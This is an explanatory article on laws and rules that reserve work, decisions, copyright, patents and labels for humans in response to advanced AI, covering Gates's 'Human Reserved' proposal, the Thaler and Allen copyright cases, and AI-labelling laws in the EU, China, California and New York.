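# Laws and rules that reserve activities for humans in response to advanced AI

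## What it means to reserve an activity for humans

A human-only rule, or reservation, keeps an activity, a decision, a right or a status for humans even where artificial intelligence (AI) could do the work. Legislatures, courts, unions, professional bodies and contest organisers all make these rules. Some are far older than AI. The people who first required a licence to practise medicine, for example, wanted to keep out unqualified practitioners, but the requirement also excludes machines. Other rules respond to AI systems that now match or beat trained people at many kinds of work. The subject drew wide attention in August 2026, when Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft, proposed that governments set some work aside for people.

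### Gates's "Human Reserved" proposal

In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) called for a plan to manage the arrival of advanced AI. Earlier machines took over particular kinds of labour and created new jobs that needed human thinking. Gates argued that AI can replace the thinking too, and that it will spread through law, medicine, software and manufacturing within about a decade. His plan includes a domain he calls "Human Reserved". As AI and robots improve, he wrote, "we'll set aside certain things for only people to do" (quoted in The National, 2026).

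The word "reserve" alludes to nature reserves, where people could build but choose not to because too much would be lost. Similarly, a reserved activity is one that a machine could do. Gates's example is a robot that tells a patient they have a disease nobody can cure. He sees no technical obstacle to this but thinks a robot should not do it. The idea goes back to his father's illness. His father had Alzheimer's disease and died in 2020, and his paid carers knew when he was hungry even when he could not tell them.

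Gates would also reserve work for economic reasons, where automation would displace many people who cannot easily change jobs. He writes that a 55-year-old who has worked in construction their whole career will not find it fulfilling to be sent to work in an elder care facility. The two motives lead to protections that last for different lengths of time. In an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates described a permanent form, "forever this job is done by humans", and a temporary one for workers who cannot realistically start again, such as manufacturing workers late in their careers. He said humans are clearly better suited to childcare and jury service. In education and health care, he would protect the professions but let their members use AI to do more. He expects the boundary to vary between countries. Japan, with a shrinking workforce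 and too few young people to look after the old, might welcome robot caregivers that another country forbids.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, objects to the proposal in *The turbulent AI era is here* (2026). He argues that people want a secure and meaningful life, not jobs as such, and that a job is currently the only way for most of them to get one. This counts heavily against the temporary form, since a government that could provide security by other means would have much less reason to restrict the machines. It is a weak objection to the bedside example, where the patient's interest is at stake rather than the doctor's salary.

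Gates told Axios that "in a very extreme form" he could imagine a country reserving 40% of jobs at the outset, but that he could get no higher. GeekWire reported that in trying to reach that number, partly in conversation with the chatbot Claude, he had considered shorter workdays and earlier retirement. These measures would spread the remaining work over more people without keeping any additional task away from machines, so the 40% may overstate what human-only rules could do alone. Gates gave the figure in interviews, and the essay contains no calculation to support it.

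Gates says he does not know who would decide what to reserve or by what criteria, how to stop companies from using robots anyway, or what would happen to trade if one country let robots make a product and another did not. Nevertheless, on 4 December 2026 he published a letter asking the incoming US Congress to consider reserving certain jobs, including teaching (Fried, 2026, *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*). In the letter, he refers to work that "should not be automated and should be reserved for humans" (Marsano, 2026, *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*). He also asks for tax rules that favour employment over automation.

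### The tax on tokens and robots

The tax request goes back to the August essay, in which Gates proposed taxing robots and AI tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill their models' work. An American employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually deduct the cost of a robot immediately as a business expense. Gates concludes that the tax system pushes employers towards machines, and that taxing the machines would slow the move away from human labour "a little" while paying for retraining and a stronger safety net. He wants the tax targeted so that it does not make medicine or education more expensive. He accepts critics' point that such a tax is inefficient, but replies that a society with so much innovation can tolerate some inefficiency to keep people employed.

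Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disputed the forecast within days. According to *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (Pringle, 2026), he argues that companies that become more productive hire more people, because most of them want to grow. He therefore expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, including many in skilled trades such as plumbing and electrical work. He concedes that it will disrupt many jobs along the way. He does not object to taxation in general and is "perfectly fine" with proposals to tax the very rich more.

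Huang and Gates disagree about whether companies will still need people in order to grow. Huang's precedents come from a time when they did. Gates expects companies to buy more AI instead, but the evidence he cites so far is modest. Employment has fallen among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI and has held up among their older colleagues. Both men also have a stake in the outcome. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, and Gates still has investments in the technology industry, though he says any profits will go to his foundation. If Huang is right, the tax and the temporary protections address a problem that will not occur. The case for keeping robots away from the bedside would be unaffected, because it does not depend on a shortage of jobs.

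### Five kinds of rule

Much of what Gates proposes already exists in law under other names. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, lists five ways American law already privileges humans. Rinehart uses them to argue that clever software does not transform an economy by itself, because a superintelligent lawyer is of limited use if a human lawyer still has to file the motion. The table shows his headings beside a slightly different division, which sorts rules by what they leave to people and also covers prizes, copyright and labels.

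| Kind of rule | What it requires | Example | Heading in Rinehart's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion rule | Only a human may do the activity at all | A profession that only licensed people may practise | Who may act |
| Staffing rule | A human must be present or employed, whatever share of the work machines do | Two crew members on a US freight train | Humans must be involved; who controls the machine |
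| Decision rule | AI may advise, but only a human may take the legally effective decision | A doctor makes the final diagnosis after an AI system has summarised the evidence | Who decides |
| Recognition rule | AI may do the activity, but a legal right, prize or status goes only to human work | Copyright, for which US law requires a human author | None |
| Disclosure rule | People must declare their use of AI, or may certify work as human; the rule forbids nothing | A compulsory label on an AI-made advertisement | None |

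Rinehart treats "who controls the machine" as a separate category because the person in control may do almost nothing in ordinary operation. His example is the airline cockpit, which must have a pilot and a copilot even when automated systems fly the aircraft. In the table, this counts as a staffing rule because it requires a person in the seat. His last heading, "who bears responsibility", has no row in the table. It covers corporate officers who must certify regulatory filings and brokers who must supervise trading algorithms. Both requirements make someone answerable for the result, either through a signature, which works like a decision rule, or through supervision, which works like a staffing rule.

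His list leaves out recognition and disclosure rules because he was looking for laws that will limit AI's effect on the economy, and these two kinds let AI do the work. A disclosure rule is the weakest way to reserve an activity for humans, but it still counts because it can reserve the right to describe a work as human-made.

An exclusion rule keeps the work itself for humans. A staffing rule keeps people paid, though possibly for very little work. A decision rule preserves human authority but may save few jobs, since one official can sign many machine-prepared decisions in a day.

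### What a reservation is not

Most current rules that require a human are safety rules. A person checks the output because the system still makes mistakes, an arrangement engineers call a "human in the loop". Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026) notes that the usual argument for oversight weakens as the technology improves, whereas "Human Reserved" is meant to apply even after the machine has become reliable. Gates expects the largest change for workers when AI becomes nearly error-free, because companies will then have every financial incentive to drop the human checker. A safety rule therefore loses its justification at about the time workers most need protection.

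A tax differs from an exclusion rule because it raises the price of using a machine but leaves the employer free to pay it. In one of Gates's examples, a worker paid $20 an hour loses a job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. On cost alone, a tax would have to exceed $10 an hour to save that job, or $15 if the robot's cost fell to $5. An exclusion rule doesn't need adjusting as robots get cheaper, but it raises no money. Some token taxes are meant mainly to raise money. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a US bill whose revenue would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Such a tax would fund new human work elsewhere rather than preserve the jobs lost to AI.

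A customer's preference for human work is not a reservation either, because it binds nobody else and lasts only as long as enough customers can afford it. Many people will pay extra for a hand-thrown pot or a live pianist, and may continue to do so however good machines become. Disclosure rules can help these customers find what they want, and a majority can turn its preference into a legal prohibition that also covers people who would have chosen the machine.

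### A test, and four hard cases

A rule reserves an activity for humans if its justification would still hold even if AI did the job better and more cheaply. "Better" has to be judged by a measure that ignores who did the work, such as fewer crashes or more accurate diagnoses. Otherwise anyone who values a human presence can answer that the machine is never really better, and the test won't distinguish reservations from similar rules. The test concerns a rule's justification rather than whether it is still in force, because legislatures often leave a rule on the books long after its purpose has gone. An obsolete safety rule may keep machines out for decades without anyone having decided that it should.

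Even temporary protection passes this test. A rule that shields older factory workers exists because machines are cheaper. Unlike a safety rule, which expires once machines are good enough, it lasts until those workers retire.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School put almost the same question to the public in a working paper of October 2025. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each respondent rated a sample of the occupations twice, once for AI as it then was and once for an imagined AI that outperformed humans at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations with existing AI to 58% with the imagined AI, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Resistance to AI did not change in a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. About 12%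 of occupations met strong moral resistance regardless of how well AI performed, according to Search Engine Journal.

These are opinions about a hypothetical machine, and the 12% counts occupations rather than jobs, though some occupations employ millions of people and others a few thousand. Still, 12% is far below 40%. Unless the resisted occupations are unusually large, a country that reserved as much work as Gates can imagine would have to reserve most of it for economic reasons, the ones Huang and Downes dispute.

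Under this test, the requirement for two people in an airline cockpit is fairly clearly a safety rule, although it takes the form of a staffing rule. Its justification would disappear if aircraft without pilots crashed less often. The rule could become a reservation if a legislature later decided to keep it for a new reason, to protect pilots' careers.

A surgeon who operates under the guidance of an AI system both performs the operation and talks with the patient. Few patients would choose a higher risk of death to have a human operate, so the rule that reserves operations for licensed surgeons probably fails the test. Telling a patient that the tumour has spread is Gates's example of work to reserve, and a rule that reserved it for humans would pass. Reservations may therefore fit tasks better than whole occupations, which makes them easier to justify but means they protect fewer jobs.

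A novelist is free to edit drafts that an AI system wrote, but rules about recognition determine whether the book can have copyright or enter a prize for human authors. Such a rule passes the test, since nobody proposes to admit machines to a human prize once they write well enough. The book may be hard to classify, because there are many degrees of editing between AI-assisted work, which a human makes using AI as a tool, and AI-generated work, which AI produces with little human control over the result.

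The judge who adopts an AI draft is the hardest case of the four. Even if the drafts were more consistent than human judgments and cost almost nothing, many people would still want a person to decide whether someone goes to prison, just as Gates would still want a human jury. The decision rule therefore passes the test. But a judge could comply fully with the rule by signing each draft unread. That judge would be a nominal human, a person who fills a reserved role on paper while AI in effect does the work or decides. We can use the test to identify a genuine reservation, but not to tell whether anyone is exercising the reserved power.

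The question reaches beyond employment because people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation these depend on. Some researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Employers and governments have to take account of people partly because they need their work, consent and cooperation. Once no institution needs them, people may no longer be able to change what institutions do.

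## Copyright and patents that only human creators can obtain

In the United States, only a work with a human author can have copyright. Anyone may still generate a picture or a novel with AI, publish it and sell it, but they cannot use copyright to stop others from copying it. The human authorship requirement is therefore a recognition rule, meaning that it withholds a property right without prohibiting any activity.

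Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy and distribute a work, usually for the author's life plus 70 years. The right arises as soon as the work exists. Registration with the U.S. Copyright Office is voluntary, but American authors generally need it before they can sue for infringement. The main American disputes over AI authorship have therefore begun with an application to the Office.

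### The machine named as author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to the U.S. Copyright Office to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture produced by an AI system he had built and called the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Office refused. Thaler asked it to reconsider twice, each time confirming that the picture had no human author in the traditional sense and arguing that the law should not require one. A federal district court sided with the Office, and so did the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, on 18 March 2025.

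Writing for the three appeal judges, Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, began from the fact that the Copyright Act of 1976 never defines "author". She looked at what the Act takes for granted about authors and found seven signs that they must be human:

1. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, and a machine cannot own property.
2. Copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, or for a fixed term that approximates a human lifespan.
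3. After an author's death, the power to end earlier transfers of the copyright passes to a widow or widower, children or grandchildren.
4. A transfer of copyright needs the owner's signature.
5. Unpublished works have protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and a machine has neither.
6. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, and machines do not intend anything.
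7. Wherever the Act mentions machines, they are tools, with owners who can service and repair them.

Several of these points are weak on their own. Plenty of human authors die without children, and in the nineteenth century American law recognised married women as authors although coverture barred them from owning the copyright in their books. The case of married women seems to contradict the first item on the list. Millett replies that none of the seven provisions sets a necessary condition for authorship. She argues that the Act as a whole makes sense if authors are human and becomes absurd if they are machines, because its provisions for an author's widow would then have to apply to machines.

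Companies are a harder counterexample, because a company can be the legal author of what its employees create. Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee. Millett answers that the Act only allows an employer to be "considered the author", which she reads as an instant transfer of rights from a human creator. The rule therefore reserves authorship for humans but not ownership. A film studio can own thousands of copyrights if people did the creative work. A studio that wants exclusive rights thus has a reason to keep people involved, which gives them some leverage. How much leverage they have depends on how much human work copyright requires.

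The court also relied on history. The Office raised the question of computer authorship in a report to Congress in 1966 and formally required a human author in 1973. In 1978, a commission created by Congress to study new technology concluded that a computer was an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, that did only what a person directed. The judges inferred that Congress had the same understanding when it passed the Act in 1976. This history is good evidence of what Congress meant by "author", but the commission's description of computers is badly out of date, because image generators now determine many details that their users don't specify.

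Thaler also warned that the rule would discourage creative work. Millett responds that copyright exists to benefit the public by encouraging people to create, and that the Creativity Machine does not respond to economic incentives. This reason does not depend on the quality of the machine's pictures, so the rule reserves copyright for humans rather than setting a standard that better machines will eventually meet. The reason might not apply to a machine that did respond to incentives. Millett accepts that people may build one, mentions the android Data from *Star Trek*, and leaves the problem to Congress.

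The court did not decide whether the Constitution, which lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "Authors", also requires a human author. If only the Act requires one, Congress could admit machines by ordinary law rather than needing a constitutional amendment. The court also did not decide whether Thaler himself was the author because he had built and used the machine. He had lost the right to argue this in court by not raising it with the Office in time. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves the decision standing without endorsing its reasoning.

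### How much control makes someone an author

Thaler also claimed to be the author himself, but the judges could not consider that claim. Most users of AI would make a similar one, naming themselves rather than the machine as author. The Copyright Office then has to decide how much of the work the user created.

The current test comes from the U.S. Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). Copyright does not cover purely AI-generated material, or material where a human had too little control over the "expressive elements", meaning the particular words, lines, colours or notes that express an idea. Anyone may use the idea itself. Authors do not lose protection by using AI as a tool, and human work that remains perceptible in the output, such as a drawing the user fed into the system, keeps its copyright. The Office decides each case on its facts, but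 it concluded that prompts alone did not give users enough control with the technology then generally available.

Guidance that the U.S. Copyright Office (2023) published two years earlier illustrates this reasoning with an example. A user who asks a system for a poem about copyright law in the style of William Shakespeare can expect a poem on that subject that sounds something like Shakespeare. But the system determines the rhymes, the structure and the words of every line, which are what copyright in a poem protects. The Office compares the user to a patron who commissions a painting and may describe it in detail, but does not paint it.

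The U.S. Copyright Office argues that if one prompt can lead to twelve different pictures, the person who wrote it did not decide what any of them would look like. The image generator Midjourney produced twelve quite different images from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", according to the Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court filing about another Midjourney image. The pitcher's shape, the shade of green and the colour of the owl's eyes all varied. Another user asked for a happy white bunny with low ears and got several with high ears and at least one that looked unhappy. Midjourney's own instructions warned that someone who asked for a party with "no cake" would probably get a cake.

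Repeatedly revising a prompt doesn't help a user obtain copyright either. The Copyright Office compares it to "re-rolling" the dice, because each attempt produces another output to choose from but gives the user no more control over how the system makes it. The hours spent don't count, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that copyright rewards originality, not effort.

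In *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) argues that the Office is too strict. He points out that copyright can protect an original combination of ideas, and that a novelist can win an infringement suit against someone who took the plot, characters and sequence of events without copying a sentence. If a prompt lays out a detailed plot and the AI system follows it, the output contains something the user created, even if the system chose every word. Sookman also denies that unpredictable results rule out authorship. In his view, a person who rejects hundreds of outputs until one matches what they had in mind may have exercised enough judgment to meet copyright's low standard of originality.

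The argument about plots is stronger than the one about rejecting outputs. The Office already accepts that a user's own drawing stays protected when it is still visible in the output, and it is hard to see why a detailed plot should be treated differently. The protection would be thin, covering the plot but not the prose. Rejecting outputs is less convincing as a form of authorship, because an editor does not become the author of a manuscript by rejecting others.

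Even if the Office is right, its conclusion about prompts may not last. It describes what image generators could do at the time, and the Office has said that future systems might give users so much control that the machine's part becomes mechanical. In January 2026 its lawyers added that their arguments did not concern newer models, released from early 2025, which let people edit an image step by step in plain English. Most rules that require a human become harder to satisfy as AI takes over more of the work, but this one could become easier, because a system that follows instructions more exactly gives the user more control over the result. A better system can also produce something good from a prompt written with little effort, but the user still owns no copyright in the result.

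### Three works between human and machine

The Office has applied its test to works that fall between Thaler's picture and an ordinary painting. Of these, the most like Thaler's is Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that won an art prize at a state fair. Allen applied to register it in September 2022 as its sole author and did not mention AI. The examiner knew about Midjourney because the prize had made national news, and asked Allen how he had used it. Allen said that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four images each time, and he selected images and requested variations until he accepted one. He then retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. He refused to reveal the prompts, comparing this to explaining a magic trick.

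The Office offered to register Allen's own changes if he stated on the form that his claim did not cover the underlying image. Allen wanted to register the whole picture, and after two more refusals he sued in the federal court in Colorado. In August 2025 he asked for judgment without a trial, according to Artificial Inventor's *Allen v Perlmutter*. He compares Midjourney to a camera. The Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photograph can have an author, and photographers often benefit from luck. He also relies on a 1951 decision in which the judges suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accidental result as his own.

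The U.S. Copyright Office replies that the photographer in the 1884 case posed his subject and arranged the costume, draperies and light, and that the engraver at least made his slip with his own hand. Allen could only accept or reject whole images, and nothing in the record shows that his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the last. This answers the camera comparison fairly well for the 2022 version of Midjourney. The government's claim that no prompt could have described the image fully enough is weaker, because its lawyers have never seen the prompts. But keeping the prompts secret probably hurts Allen more than the government, because he cannot show that the picture matches anything he asked for.

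The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, when the law firm Faegre Drinker discussed it in *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). A ruling may settle less than artists hope, because judges defer to an agency's findings of fact, and the court could uphold the refusal simply because Allen would not sign the disclaimer. The Office also argues that even if Allen wins, the court can only order it to reconsider his application.

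Kristina Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* received partial protection. Kashtanova wrote the story and made the pictures with Midjourney, using, by their account, hundreds or thousands of prompts. The US Copyright Office registered the comic without knowing this, began to cancel the registration when it found out, and issued a narrower one in February 2023. Kashtanova has copyright in the text and in the selection and arrangement of the text and pictures, but not in the individual pictures. Copyright would therefore not stop someone from printing an image of the heroine on a T-shirt, but it would stop them from reprinting the comic.

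The Copyright Office went further when it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a single image with no text. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI company Invoke, generated a starting picture, then repeatedly marked small areas for the software to fill again and chose the results he wanted. The Office at first refused to register the image, but in January 2025 it accepted it for the selection, coordination and arrangement of its AI-generated parts, much as it might accept a collage of pictures that the artist did not draw.

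Allen and Keirsey both chose among machine-generated outputs, but Allen chose between finished pictures, while Keirsey chose the pieces and decided where each should go. That distinction is defensible, but doing what Keirsey did is not difficult. Anyone with similar software can replace a picture area by area and obtain copyright in the arrangement without drawing anything.

### What the rule changes in practice

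The rule has most effect on businesses that need to keep competitors from copying their work. A publisher that released a wholly AI-generated novel could not use copyright to stop a rival from selling the same text. A shop that generates a poster for next week's sale loses little, because competitors have little reason to copy it. A company can often protect the version it sells by adding enough human editing or arrangement, though a competitor may still copy the unprotected parts.

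Limiting copyright to human work could help or hurt human creators. They can sell a work that the buyer can own exclusively, which a machine cannot offer. But the rule also puts AI-generated material in the public domain, and pictures that anyone can use for free compete with the work of paid illustrators. During its study, the U.S. Copyright Office heard both that protecting AI output would encourage more creative work and that a flood of such output would weaken people's incentive to create. The Office recommended no change in the law, and most of those who commented on the question agreed that wholly AI-generated material should stay outside copyright.

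Enforcement depends largely on applicants' honesty. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's 2023 guidance, applicants must disclose any AI-generated content that is more than trivial, exclude it from their claim and briefly explain what the human author contributed. A one-line explanation is enough, and applicants don't have to list every tool or calculate percentages. If the Office learns that an application left out essential information, it may cancel the registration. In an infringement suit, a court may disregard the registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth.

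These penalties deter some people much more than others. Someone who wrote half a book and generated the rest could lose the whole registration by hiding the generated half, when a short disclaimer would have protected the human half. Someone who generated the entire book has little to lose, since an honest application would have failed anyway. Thaler lost after telling the Office how his picture was made. If he had named himself as the artist and left the machine out, the examiner would probably have had no reason to refuse him, and he would have become a nominal human author. Allen's omission came to light because he had won a prize.

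Few copyright registrations disclose AI material. In May 2026 Shira Perlmutter, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, told a Senate subcommittee that the Office had registered more than 7,000 claims with disclaimed AI material (Perlmutter, 2026, *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*). That is a running total, and sixteen months earlier the Office had spoken only of "hundreds". The Office issued 415,780 registrations in the 2025 fiscal year alone (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025). If it kept up that pace, works with an AI disclaimer made up a little over 1% of registrations between January 2025 and May 2026.

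So low a share has some innocent explanations. Someone who uses AI to correct spelling or suggest a title has nothing to disclose, and many people who generate pictures never try to register them. But some applicants are surely failing to disclose their use of AI, either because they don't know they have to or because they expect nobody to check. Perlmutter promised more guidance on disclaimers later in 2026, which may help confused applicants. It will do less about those who lie, and examiners can't reliably tell from a finished text or image whether a person or an AI made it.

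### Other countries' rules

Unlike American law, British law protects computer-generated works that have no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of such a work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation, and protection lasts 50 years. If Thaler's picture had come under that section, he would have had a reasonable claim to the copyright. The section gives the machine no rights, but it lets a person own the copyright without having done the creative work. In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation that asked, among other things, whether to keep this protection.

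Chinese courts have reached different results under a copyright law that requires an original intellectual achievement. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a portrait that a man had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. It found that the way he chose and adjusted his prompts and settings reflected his own judgment. A court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, later refused to protect Midjourney images of a butterfly-shaped chair because the designer had not shown enough original contribution. Both courts looked for human input, but the Beijing court accepted prompting as evidence of it, which the US Copyright Office does not.

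Article 25 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 amended the country's copyright law to specify that it protects works of human intellect. Works created with the help of AI qualify if they result from the author's own intellectual work. This is close to the American position, but the Italian text does not set how much intellectual work a person must do, so judges will have to decide.

### Inventions without an inventor

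Thaler also tested patent law by naming another of his systems, DABUS, as the sole inventor on two American patent applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against him, mainly because the Patent Act describes an inventor as an "individual", a word that ordinarily means a human being. This text was much easier to interpret than the one in the copyright case.

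As with copyright, the ruling does not prevent people from using AI. The US Patent and Trademark Office's guidance of November 2025 treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases. A human must still have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and complete idea of it in their own mind. This guidance replaced a version from February 2024 that used the test for joint human inventors to decide whether a person had contributed significantly alongside the AI.

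The conception standard is easy to apply when a chemist designs a molecule and uses software to check it. It is much harder to apply when the software proposes the molecule and the chemist only recognizes that it is promising. More money is also at stake than in most copyright disputes. A drug company may spend years on clinical trials because it expects a patent to keep competitors out, and it could lose that patent by admitting that a machine conceived the molecule. The company therefore has a strong reason to find an employee whose contribution it can describe as conception. If the machine conceived the whole molecule, the company usually cannot claim only the human part, as Kashtanova did with the text of the comic.

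### Credit without property

Academic journals also reserve authorship for humans, although it gives them credit rather than ownership. In early 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on good practice, said that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors adopted a similar rule that year. Researchers may use AI but should disclose it, and the human authors must answer for everything in the paper, including the parts AI wrote.

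This reason applies however good the paper is, because someone must still be able to answer questions about it, correct it and face the consequences if the data turn out to be false. Responsibility and credit can belong to different parties, however. If an AI system finds a proof and a mathematician checks it, the mathematician can reasonably vouch for the result, but a byline with only the mathematician's name will suggest to most readers that a human found it. The disclosure requirement corrects that impression only for those who read the note on methods. A company that would rather credit its model can post the paper under the model's name on its own website, where no journal's rule applies.

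## Labels that separate human work from AI work

Most novels, songs and advertisements come without a note on how they were made, so people usually take their origin on trust. This is a problem for any reservation that depends on people choosing human work, because a reader who prefers novels by people, or a contest judge who wants to exclude generated pictures, first has to know which works were generated by AI. Disclosure rules are meant to provide that information.

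Few people can identify AI-generated music without help. In an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, which the French streaming service Deezer published in November 2025, 97% could not tell fully AI-generated songs from human ones. Deezer was then receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 34% of all new uploads. It uses its own tool to detect these tracks, tags albums that contain them, and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. They accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged much of that to be fraud, with bots playing the songs to collect royalties.

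A label can go on AI work or on human work, and the choice determines who bears the burden. A compulsory label on AI work burdens the people who use AI and the companies that supply it. It also has to be enforced, because anyone who wants to pass AI work off as human gains by leaving the label off. A certificate on human work burdens human creators, who must apply for it and perhaps keep drafts as proof of human authorship, which used to be assumed. They want the certificate, so nobody has to force them to apply. The choice also affects what people can infer from an unmarked item. An unlabelled picture may look like human work where the law requires AI labels, but where human certificates are voluntary, an uncertified novel may be by a human author who didn't apply.

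### What the labelling laws require

The European Union's AI Act has some of the broadest labelling requirements. The European Commission's text of *Article 50* requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the sound, images, video and text the systems produce in a way that software can detect. Organisations that use the systems must tell the public about deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos that would falsely appear authentic. People must be able to see or hear the notice without special tools, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Someone who makes a deepfake for private, non-professional purposes falls outside the Act, even if they post it on social media. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

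These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. This delay was part of a package of amendments to the Act that the EU published nine days before the duties began, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

The Act is less strict about text. A publisher must label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission says that the reviewer must examine the substance, and that correcting the spelling is not enough. A newspaper can therefore print an article written entirely by AI without a visible label, provided an editor has properly reviewed it. The exemption favors human judgment, much as a rule reserving decisions for humans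 would, but it doesn't help readers who want text written by a human. Readers also can't tell whether the editor reviewed the article carefully or approved it without reading it.

Companies can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which appeared in June 2026 and includes an optional EU icon for labels. According to the Commission, 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, 103 of which signed the section on marking. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Midjourney, whose images feature in the copyright disputes. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law.

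China acted earlier and asks for more that people can see. Since 1 September 2025 the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) have required AI services to put a hidden label in each file's metadata and, for many kinds of output, a notice that users can see or hear. Platforms then sort what people post into three tiers:

- Content is AI-generated if the metadata contain the hidden label.
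- It is possibly AI-generated if there is no hidden label but the user declares it.
- It is suspected of being AI-generated if the user declares nothing but the platform finds traces of AI.

Human work can get the suspicion label by mistake. The measures forbid people to harm others through improper labelling, but describe no procedure for an illustrator to have such a label removed. Under a large exception, a user may ask for a copy without the visible label, as long as the service explains that the user is now responsible for labelling it and keeps a log for at least six months. Well-known companies such as the AI developer DeepSeek and the video platform Douyin complied at the start, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). The developer Zhipu AI also added a disclaimer to text that users copy out of its chatbot.

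California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, seven months later than planned. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), it requires large AI providers to embed a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems generate, let users add a visible label, and supply a free tool for checking files. The act does not cover text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

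The visible option lasted about eight weeks, until an amendment, SB 1000, abolished it on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the amendment kept the hidden mark and extended the law from generators with more than one million monthly users to every image, video or audio generator available to the public in California. The governor signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks the same day, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

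Californians will therefore see no label on a picture unless the platform reads the hidden marks and displays the result. The 2025 version of the Act requires large platforms to start doing this in January 2027. From January 2028, camera makers must let customers attach a similar record to the pictures they take. This record is more like a certificate than an AI label, because it gives photographers evidence that a picture came from a camera.

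New York's law covers only advertising. Since 9 June 2026 advertisers have had to disclose any "synthetic performer", which Manatt's *New York Synthetic Performer Law* describes as a digital figure that gives the impression of a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. They must do so even if the advertisement misleads no one (Croke Fairchild, *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect*, 2026), but only if they actually know about the performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one (McDermott, *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*). A similar bill that California's legislature passed in 2026 would also cover audio-only advertisements (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026).

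The law firm MSK notes that the New York bill's official justification mentions false news and the difficulty of telling fact from fiction. The bill could also help actors, but only indirectly. A large advertiser can easily afford the $1,000 penalty, and complying costs even less because it only requires adding a line of text. Actors keep the work only if audiences dislike what that line tells them and advertisers care about that reaction.

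### Undisclosed AI in election videos

By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos in the US midterm elections that were made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose the use of AI, Fortune reported that month in "Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads".

Some of the 70% may not have broken any law, since state rules differ and some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage. Others made deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. The true rate of non-disclosure may be higher than 70%, because unlabeled AI videos are harder for researchers to find than labeled ones. Campaigns also have more reason than most advertisers to hide their use of AI, since they need the audience's trust only until election day.

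### Certificates of human work

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" certificate in January 2025. An author registers a book on the Guild's website, attests that a human wrote the text, and signs a licence to use the Guild's trademark on the cover and in publicity. Authors can still use AI for minor purposes such as checking spelling and grammar. Readers can look up certified books in a public database.

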